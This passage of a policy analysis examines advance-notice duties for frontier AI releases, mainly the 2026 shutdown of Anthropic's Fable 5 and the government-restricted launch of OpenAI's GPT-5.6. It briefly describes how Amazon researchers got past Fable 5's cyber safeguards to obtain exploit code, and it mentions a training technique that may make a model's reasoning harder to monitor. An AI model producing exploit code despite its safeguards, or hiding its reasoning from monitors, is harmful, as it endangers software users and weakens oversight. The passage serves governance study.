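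Going public makes it harder for a developer to warn investors privately. A listed company generally can't tell selected shareholders about a material decision before it tells the public unless they agree to keep it confidential, and those shareholders then can't trade on the news. An investor that wants the kind of early notice Microsoft lacked in 2023 would have to accept those limits.

The duties differ most for the decisions that matter to safety but may not move a share price:

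| Decision | OpenAI to California's attorney general | Anthropic to its Trust | Listed company to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | 21 days before | In advance; five days under the 2024 charter | Within four business days after |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | No duty in the agreement | None known | Within four business days after |
| Transfer of a very capable model | No specific duty | In advance, under the charter before listing | No specific duty |
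| Weaker safety framework | Only if it changes the safety committee's authority | Consultation, under company policy | No specific duty |

Investors may still learn from a quarterly report that a company has weakened its safety framework if the change creates a material financial risk. But dropping a safeguard could save the company money, and its lawyers might reasonably conclude that the change creates no such risk and that the company doesn't have to report it.

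### Changes to safety frameworks

The main laws and codes require developers to disclose changes to their safety frameworks, but not in advance. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The New York and Illinois laws also set no waiting period before a change. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to give the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why.

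A company can promise more than this. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving a change, and required the company to update the public version before the change took effect. Such a promise might still allow only an hour's warning. But if a developer puts a fixed notice period in the framework that SB 53 requires, California can enforce it.

Suppose Heron's developer has a rule that outsiders must test a model's safeguards before staff use it. On 1 June the managers realise that the testers won't finish by 15 June, when internal use is due to begin, and they drop the rule. The AI Office should hear about the change by about 8 June, a week before staff start using Heron. Californians might not hear until 1 July, 16 days after staff start. If the developer had to give 21 days' notice, as OpenAI must for a change of mission, the change could not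 take effect until 22 June. Staff would have to wait an extra week, unless the testers finished sooner.

A company can also change its commitments without amending the original document, as OpenAI did in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company and commits OpenAI to stopping further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. The Frontier Governance Framework applies largely to models released outside the company and omits the commitment to stop.

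OpenAI did not formally lower its own standards, because it kept the Preparedness Framework in force. But it risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, so promises found only in the older one are harder to enforce. A duty to give notice before "modifying" a framework would not clearly have applied, because OpenAI wrote a second document and left the first unchanged. Legislators could instead require notice whenever a company adopts a framework to comply with the law that omits a safeguard it has promised elsewhere.

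On 18 August OpenAI gave advance notice that it would update its Preparedness Framework and adopt new safeguards. The announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and a preliminary finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The existing framework had envisaged an update before any model reached that level. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the updated framework had still not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. Outsiders knew that the rules would change but not how, so they had little to comment on.

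Requiring a notice period for every revision would be a mistake, because a developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards should fix it the same day. The requirement could cover only changes that remove or relax a commitment. Developers and officials would sometimes disagree about which changes qualify, particularly when a company replaces a precise rule with a broader one and calls it stronger. Companies might also promise less in the first place, because a company with a vague framework rarely needs to weaken it. Minimum standards would address that problem better than notice would.

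### Dismissing an executive without warning

Toner's reason for secrecy is a good objection to any rule requiring a board to announce a dismissal beforehand. An executive who learns of the plan can lobby investors, rally the staff or destroy evidence. The more serious the suspected misconduct, the more the directors need surprise. A duty to tell officials first would also let them press the board to keep an executive they liked.

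A confidential notice to one official might avoid some of these problems but would probably achieve little. If the OpenAI directors had told California's attorney general on the Thursday night, he would have had no obvious reason to stop them and no time to investigate.

Officials had much better reasons to want information over the following days. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives, Murati and Emmett Shear, while most of its employees threatened to leave for another company. A safety institute could reasonably have asked who controlled access to the model weights, and who would keep the security systems running if the staff left. A board could answer both questions within hours of a dismissal without giving advance warning. A duty to answer such questions could also apply when a company loses its head of safety, who may be too junior for the securities rules to cover. OpenAI's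 head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in.

Advance notice could then apply to the new leaders' decisions. Suppose Heron's developer dismisses its chief executive on 20 September, 11 days before the public release. That day, the board tells the safety institute who may now approve the release. If the interim chief gives notice on 21 September of a plan to remove one of Heron's safeguards, a 21-day notice rule would keep the safeguard in place until 12 October. The company could still release Heron on 1 October, but only with the safeguard.

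An internal duty to tell directors before a major release would address Toner's complaint about ChatGPT. The board could still act in secret, because the duty would only require managers to inform directors. California's agreement with OpenAI comes close to creating such a duty, since it entitles the chair of the safety committee to all the information the company's directors regularly receive. But that would not have helped in November 2022, when, by Toner's account, the directors had received no information about ChatGPT's release.

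## Does notice change what happens? Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in summer 2026

Supporters of advance notice assume that people who hear about a decision early will act differently. Two releases in the summer of 2026 give some idea of whether they do. Anthropic told American officials about Fable 5 before launching it, and OpenAI told them about GPT-5.6. The government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days.

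Neither company had a legal duty to notify the federal government. Officials had not yet finished the review framework under Executive Order 14409, so both companies gave notice without knowing what the government would do with it.

### Before the launch of Fable 5

Officials were already worried about Fable 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had given it to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic afterwards told officials it had added about 50 others. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China.

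An unnamed source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm's access when the government asked. But according to the *Post*, the additions had damaged officials' trust, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic then prepared two versions of its next model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners. Fable 5 was for the public, with filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

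Anthropic also told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to an unnamed source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

### The shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

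Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House about it on Thursday 11 June. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it on a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), another unnamed source said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If that is right, officials were still collecting evidence about Fable 5 after its launch.

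On Friday morning Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others to discuss the problem. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. Amodei then joined three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was too narrow to pose a serious risk, but did not persuade them.

At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone.

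Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require a single company to get a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible but finds it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

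### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

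The main technical change was a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about any serious jailbreak.

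### What each side says happened

Anthropic and the administration agree on most of the dates but not on what they told each other. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

| Question | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government cleared the launch? | The company says it had explicit approval. An unnamed source says only that officials did not object. | Unnamed officials say Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order. |
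| How much warning did Anthropic get on 12 June? | An unnamed source says officials called at 1 pm, allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. | Unnamed officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act. |
| What did officials want? | An unnamed source says they wanted both models taken down. | David Sacks says they wanted a fix or a withdrawal. |
| Did Anthropic refuse? | An unnamed source says it did not refuse to resolve the issue. | Sacks says Amodei refused. |
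| How serious was the jailbreak? | The company says weaker public models could do the same things. | Sacks says it could let someone operate a cyberweapon. |

Axios' *They screwed us* reports the company's claim of explicit approval and the complaint about the executive order. Sacks gave his account under his own name, but he was no longer the White House's AI czar and was relying partly on others. His post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), describes the account as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government.

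Both versions of Friday's timing may be partly true. An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. Officials could have spent the morning talking to other executives, as one official told Axios. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived. Anthropic therefore had more than four hours before the letter, though it may not have known it would.

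Amodei seems to have declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it is less clear whether he also refused to fix it. Anthropic needed part of the next two weeks to train the new classifier, so it could hardly have offered a finished fix that afternoon, though it could have offered to start work on one. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the shutdown.

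The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. The company later found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government had overreacted. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. A White House official told Politico that the administration felt it had "proof" from the NSA, but the administration has not published any.

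Officials may have had another reason to act. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Anthropic's answers on Friday afternoon addressed only some of the government's concerns.

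### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month before its planned launch, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June he spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The article also reports that two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked the company to restrict the launch.

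OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

OpenAI's public and private descriptions of the arrangement differ. In a memo quoted by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds more like notice than approval. OpenAI told Fortune that it sent names to the government, which gave feedback.

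The company complied but objected to the arrangement, writing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It said it was cooperating because this looked like the best route to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the general release late on Tuesday 7 July and released the model on Thursday 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities impressive. He did not specify the changes there, so it is hard to tell whether the extra 13 days made the model much safer.

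### What the early warnings achieved

Anthropic's notice probably helped before the launch, since government testers could attack the safeguards while there was still time to strengthen them. But the finding that changed officials' minds came from Amazon, after the model had been released to the public.

Amazon might have found the bypass earlier if Anthropic had given it Fable 5, with its safeguards, a few weeks before everyone else. Executive Order 14409 envisages such a preview for trusted partners. Amazon was among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview, but it couldn't have found holes in Fable 5's filters by testing a different model. With a preview, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier before customers depended on Fable 5. Telling officials the launch date did not give them a comparable chance to find the problem.

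The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence for early notice. Officials acted before the general release, so OpenAI didn't have to take the model away from the public. The company and CAISI could work on it with only about 20 customers affected. But the terms still surprised OpenAI, even though it had given officials a month's warning. If officials had asked for customer-by-customer approval in early June, the company could have chosen its first customers and finished some of the tests before 26 June.

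OpenAI's cooperation may also have had less to do with notice than with what had just happened to Anthropic. OpenAI was already talking to officials before the shutdown of Fable 5, but by the time they asked it to limit GPT-5.6, it had seen the Commerce Department disable Anthropic's best model in an afternoon. After that, few companies would have treated the request as optional.

Some people feared that developers would now tell the government less. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the export controls could discourage labs from being open about their models. In the following weeks the opposite happened, at least in public, as Anthropic promised more access and OpenAI kept its experts in Washington. But a company can volunteer its model for tests while becoming more careful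 about what it writes down, and outsiders would not notice.

### What silence meant

Anthropic's case depends heavily on how you interpret the government's response to its notices. If officials explicitly approved the launch, they reversed themselves three days later. If they just didn't object, they may have been satisfied, undecided, or unable to agree. Reports that the NSA already wanted export controls suggest at least one agency was unhappy.

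The executive order gave officials no power to refuse a launch, so Anthropic could reasonably think it didn't need an answer. But officials seem to have expected the company to treat their concerns as if they had that power. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, thought Anthropic was naive to rely on the rules as written, given its poor relations with the White House. *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes him as writing that, in practice, frontier developers now needed "an explicit green light".

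Under the merger rules described earlier, companies may close a deal once the waiting period ends, if the agencies have said nothing. The agencies can still challenge the deal later, but nobody can accuse the companies of closing it without permission. Anthropic had no equivalent date after which it could safely rely on the government's silence.

The two sides also had not published any rule for what should happen if someone found a jailbreak after the launch. Anthropic had warned when it released Fable 5 that it could not make the model immune to jailbreaks, so it regarded Amazon's discovery as the kind of thing it had predicted. But according to Politico's sources, officials thought the company had assured them the model was safe. If the two sides had agreed in May on which kinds of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model, they would have had less to argue about on 12 June.

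Anthropic has since proposed a scale for this purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. People would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

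### Who could speak for the government

Before the launch, Anthropic dealt with at least four civilian departments and offices, as well as the national security agencies. Axios does not name the official or agency whose explicit approval the company says it received. On 12 June, Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick took part in the calls. Bessent had a leading role because Mythos might endanger banks, but the legal order had to come from Lutnick's department.

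OpenAI also dealt with several government offices. Two White House offices made the request, CAISI tested the model, and Lutnick wanted everyone relevant to approve it. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official denied that anyone had given one. A company in this position can notify all its agency contacts of a release and still miss the agency that objects.

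### What a statute could have changed

Suppose Congress had already given one named official 30 days to object to a release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has before a new drug's first tests on people. To launch Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic would have had to file its notice by 10 May. The NSA would have had to raise its concerns with the official within those 30 days. The official would then have had to object in writing or let the launch go ahead. There would now be much less dispute about whether the government had cleared it.

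The deadline would not have helped with Amazon's report, which arrived two days after the launch, so a statute would also need a procedure for new evidence. Under drug law, for example, the FDA can suspend a trial already under way, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has dealt with the problems, the agency has another 30 days to respond.

Written reasons would have improved on Lutnick's letter, which Anthropic says contained no specific details of the security concern. But Anthropic had already seen a report that it correctly believed was behind the order. It disagreed with officials about how dangerous the technique was, and a more detailed letter might not have changed that.

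A formal process might have kept Fable 5 offline for longer than the 18 days the actual controls lasted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, a provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. But the Secretary would first have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult to show if several other models on the market could do the same thing. That strict standard would probably have protected Anthropic better than the bill's timetable.

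For GPT-5.6, a 30-day window starting with OpenAI's first previews would have closed at about the time of the planned launch. OpenAI would have known the last day officials could object, but officials who had not finished testing might have objected because time was running out. The preview for 20 companies was a compromise between refusing the release and allowing it. A good statute would let officials set temporary conditions like this, and require them to give reasons and an end date.

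Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, suggested relying less on release dates and assessing each company's most capable models every quarter. She told Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that tests required before a launch may be rushed because companies want to release quickly. Under quarterly assessments, officials might have examined Fable 5's safeguards without a launch a few days away, but they could miss a model finished and released between assessments.

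### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics argue that these cases created a licensing system without a law. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Ball complains that it has no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan report both remarks in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) and point out that there are no published criteria or means of appeal. In October, Conner still called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

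*Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) makes its argument through a story about a country that has no drug regulator. The government offers voluntary reviews of new drugs, and a company treats the review as optional and releases a drug without it. When some patients end up in hospital, the government bans the drug indefinitely. The story illustrates how a voluntary scheme can become binding after the first accident. It fits the officials' account better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

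The administration denies that it runs a licensing system. An unnamed White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, that all testing is voluntary, and that Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing.

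This is correct about the order but does not describe what happened to Anthropic. From 12 to 30 June, the company needed a licence under export law to let foreigners use its models. In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He also wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). These statements are hard to reconcile with a system in which nobody grants permission.

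The administration has a better argument about scope. Officials told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and Axios mentioned no government restrictions on either. So if this was licensing, it seems to have covered only a few models. But an unnamed official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which comes very close to requiring consent for the developers of those models.

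Nobody tested whether OpenAI could have refused to participate. If it had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and the government had done nothing, the administration's claim that participation was voluntary would be much more convincing.

### The limits of the comparison

OpenAI had a smoother summer than Anthropic, but its advance notice may not be the reason. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and had argued with the White House for months, while Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Fable 5. The same notices might have had a different result if they had come a month earlier or from a company with worse relations with the government.

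Both developers gave notice, so there is no similar release without notice for comparison. Nobody can know, either, whether anyone would have used Amazon's technique in a damaging attack if Fable 5 had stayed online. Cases that end in a dispute also attract more reporters, and early warnings may have led developers to fix problems during CAISI's other assessments without the public hearing about it.

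Both disputes concerned cyber capability and arose in the weeks just before or after a release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting models at this stage does not slow the development of new ones. If officials had learned of these models when training began, they would have had more time to prepare, but they would not yet have had the Amazon report to act on or finished safeguards to test.

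## How much a notice can leak

During the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, unnamed people described the private talks to reporters. Such leaks do limited damage when a model is already released or about to be. A leak from a notice sent months before release could do far more damage, depending on what the notice contains and who obtains it.

### What outsiders could gain

According to Pistillo and Stix, a leak can do harm mainly by intensifying the race between developers or by spreading a dangerous ability, because test results may show an attacker what is possible and worth stealing. Launch dates and compute figures mostly add to the race, whereas training methods and security flaws can also help somebody build or steal a dangerous model.

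Ranked from the least harmful loss to the most, the possible contents of a notice look roughly like this:

| Content | Who gains | What they could do with it | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Rivals, traders, the press | Launch first, or trade before the news | On release |
| Existence of a training run | Rivals, traders, the press | Guess the developer's plans | When the developer announces the model |
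| Planned compute | Rivals | Estimate the model's size and finishing date | Soon after release |
| Training methods | Rivals, hostile states | Build a similar model for less | When others work them out |
| Dangerous capabilities | Hostile states, criminals, the press | Decide what to steal or imitate | When other models can do the same |
| Unfixed security flaws | Hostile states, criminals | Defeat safeguards or steal the model | When the developer fixes them |
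| Model weights | Hostile states, criminals, rivals | Run the model without safeguards | When better models are freely available |

The order is a judgement about harm to the public, and a developer might rank things differently. Heron's developer could lose more money if a rival learned its training methods than if a newspaper learned that Heron was good at biology.

Details also reveal more when combined. A rival that knows only that Heron starts training on 1 March can't do much with the date. If it also knows the planned compute and the cluster's size, it can work out that the run will take 87 days and time its own launch to come first.

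A notice never needs to include weights, so recipients put them at risk only if the developer grants pre-release access by giving them a copy. But a detailed notice could help someone steal the weights. Kolt and colleagues would have developers give governments a list of known flaws in the hardware and software they use, along with their reasons for using those products anyway. Officials need something like this to judge whether a developer's security is adequate, but the same list could help a hostile intelligence service break in.

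### How the risk grows with each recipient

A simple model shows why the number of recipients matters. Suppose a developer sends a notice to n recipients, and each has a probability p of leaking it, whatever the others do. One recipient keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient's chance of leaking a notice, p, is 2 per cent and there are 20 recipients, about the number of companies that first received GPT-5.6, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. With three recipients it is about 6 per cent. To keep the risk below 5 per cent with 20 recipients, p would have to be below about 0.25 per cent. Sending more notices raises the risk in the same way, so a developer that sent ten a year to three recipients would have a 45 per cent chance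 of at least one leak a year.

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured p for AI notices, and it would differ a great deal between an intelligence agency and a hospital.

The assumption of independence is also wrong in several ways. If all 20 recipients read the notice on one government website, a single break-in exposes it, however careful the recipients are. If a break-in were the only way the notice could leak, and had a 2 per cent chance of happening, the total risk would be 2 per cent rather than 33. But recipients also share what they read, which raises the risk. If each of the 20 briefs four colleagues who are just as likely to leak, 100 people know the secret and the chance of a leak rises to 87 per cent. A long list of recipients may also raise p, since a leaker who is one of 100 suspects has less reason to worry about getting caught.

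The formula also weights every leak equally, so a press story the night before a launch counts the same as a foreign spy reading test results for six months.

### The record of leaks

Outsiders have learned about unreleased or restricted models several times, though seldom through a notice.

In March 2023, about a week after Meta started sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody, presumably one of the recipients, posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without permission, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In August 2025 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, briefly published a description of GPT-5 hours before OpenAI announced it. All three leaks seem to have come from partners or other outside recipients, but the first two involved weights, while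 the third did OpenAI little harm beyond spoiling the surprise.

Developers also leak information. In March 2026 *Fortune* found a draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model among files the company had left publicly accessible. Anthropic blamed human error. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell after the report, so even a short description of an unreleased model can be worth money to a trader who sees it first.

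On 1 September 2026, *The Information* published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had described the model as forthcoming two weeks earlier. Of the cases here, this article is the closest to what a detailed notice would contain. It concerned a change that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor, so it revealed something about both methods and risk. Nobody has publicly established who the source was.

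No public evidence shows that a government recipient leaked the contents of a confidential notice before a model's release. An unnamed source did tell reporters about the administration's request to limit GPT-5.6, but that person could have worked for the government or the developer. The lack of a proven case is only weakly reassuring, because governments have received few detailed notices, reporters protect their sources, and a spy who obtained a notice would keep quiet about it. The leaks we know about are mostly those that became public, and they may be the least dangerous.

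### What the law protects

The EU has the most explicit rule for AI. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Article 78 also allows some sharing with foreign regulators. It sets no penalty for an official who leaks, but EU staff have a separate duty of professional secrecy under the treaties.

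In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption no longer requires proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer therefore has reason to get that assurance in writing before it sends a notice. Another exemption covers classified information, which is one reason Pistillo and Stix suggest classifying the most sensitive test results.

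These exemptions only stop members of the public from demanding a notice. A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, stops officials from passing it on by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job.

California's SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law. The state may still pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, though it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer that sends a summary to one office therefore can't be sure that n in the formula will stay at one.

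Executive Order 14409 is vaguer. It makes government access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements apply when officials get access to a finished or nearly finished model. They don't apply when a developer asks whether a model still under development is covered, even though asking reveals that the model exists. Nor does the clause on choosing trusted partners limit what the partners may say. The unpublished August framework may fill these gaps. If it doesn't, a developer needs its own contract, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government.

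Under securities law, an official or partner who receives a notice in confidence and secretly trades on it can be liable for insider trading, and a 2012 statute confirmed that federal officials are not exempt. The rules may also cover trades in another company's shares. In 2024 a jury found a drug company employee liable for buying options in a similar company after learning that his own employer was about to be sold. By the same reasoning, somebody who learned from a notice that Heron could find flaws in most software might break the law by betting against a cybersecurity company. But insider-trading law would not apply to a rival that brings forward its launch after hearing of Heron's date, because the rival hasn't traded anything.

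### Designs that reduce leaks

The surest way to prevent a leak is to leave information out of the notice. A notice that reads only "we plan to release a new model on 1 October" can't reveal how anyone built the model. But such a notice is also of little use to a safety institute. Officials who want to prepare hospitals for attacks need to know roughly what the model can do.

Giving details in stages, as in the two-step reporting that BIS proposed in 2024, is a reasonable answer to this problem. Heron's developer could report the start of training in a line or two, then give test results in late May only to the people who would act on them. If 20 offices received the release date but only three named officials saw the test results, the chance of the results leaking would fall from 33 to 6 per cent, using the same invented 2 per cent chance of a leak from each recipient. The release date might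 still leak, but it would do the least harm of the details shared.

Kolt and colleagues propose splitting the information between agencies, so a biosecurity agency might see the biological results and a cybersecurity agency the hacking results. They also suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to other companies or outside experts, but admit that this may not work when readers can guess the company from the tests it ran.

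Pistillo and Stix would use governments' existing levels of secrecy to give stricter protection to results near a red line. In 2024 they believed that Britain's AI Security Institute probably handled developers' information at "official", the lowest of the country's three levels, with extra markings for sensitive and commercial material. More dangerous findings could move up to "secret", or into special compartments that admit only named people. But a hospital's software engineers don't have security clearance, so if the government classifies the discovery that Heron can break into a common type of medical device, it may have trouble telling the people who could repair the device.

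Testing on the developer's premises avoids the worst loss, because the weights never leave the building and the testers take away only their conclusions. But a developer that runs the computers could see what the testers try. This matters particularly for the NSA's classified cyber test, because the agency would have to run secret questions on a company's machines. It might therefore insist on running the model on its own computers. A secure site controlled by neither side could work, but someone would have to build it and both sides would have to trust it.

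Penalties help only if investigators can find the leaker. A developer can make this easier by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, so that a leaked passage can be traced to the copy it came from. Mistral had marked the copy of its model that leaked in 2024. Penalties work best against people who leak for money, but they may frighten honest staff more, especially if the rules don't make clear whom employees may talk to.

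### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, first reported on 1 October 2026, was partly about that question. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped run the company's work on safety cases.

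OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what they were or link them to METR or Hugging Face.

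The researchers answered on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny breaking the company's norms and give a different explanation for each of them:

- Korbak was in close contact with METR because the audit required it. The company was still writing its policies for such an investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. He has said separately that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR.
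- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

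All three deny giving *The Information* its story about Astra and say they don't know who did. They also say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. If so, the leak damaged the kind of cooperation on safety that many supporters of advance notice want.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. OpenAI has published no findings that an outsider could check, and the letter is the researchers' own description of their conduct. The two accounts of Korbak's case may also be compatible, because talking to METR could have been his job and OpenAI could still believe he told METR things he shouldn't have. Wang's case, as she describes it, didn't involve an outside evaluator.

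A developer that invites an evaluator in needs to decide beforehand what its staff may say. The researchers ask OpenAI to do this so that employees don't have to guess what is allowed. A notice law could go further and protect employees who answer an authorised evaluator's questions honestly. SB 53 doesn't clearly do so. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR.

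### When secrecy hides bad decisions

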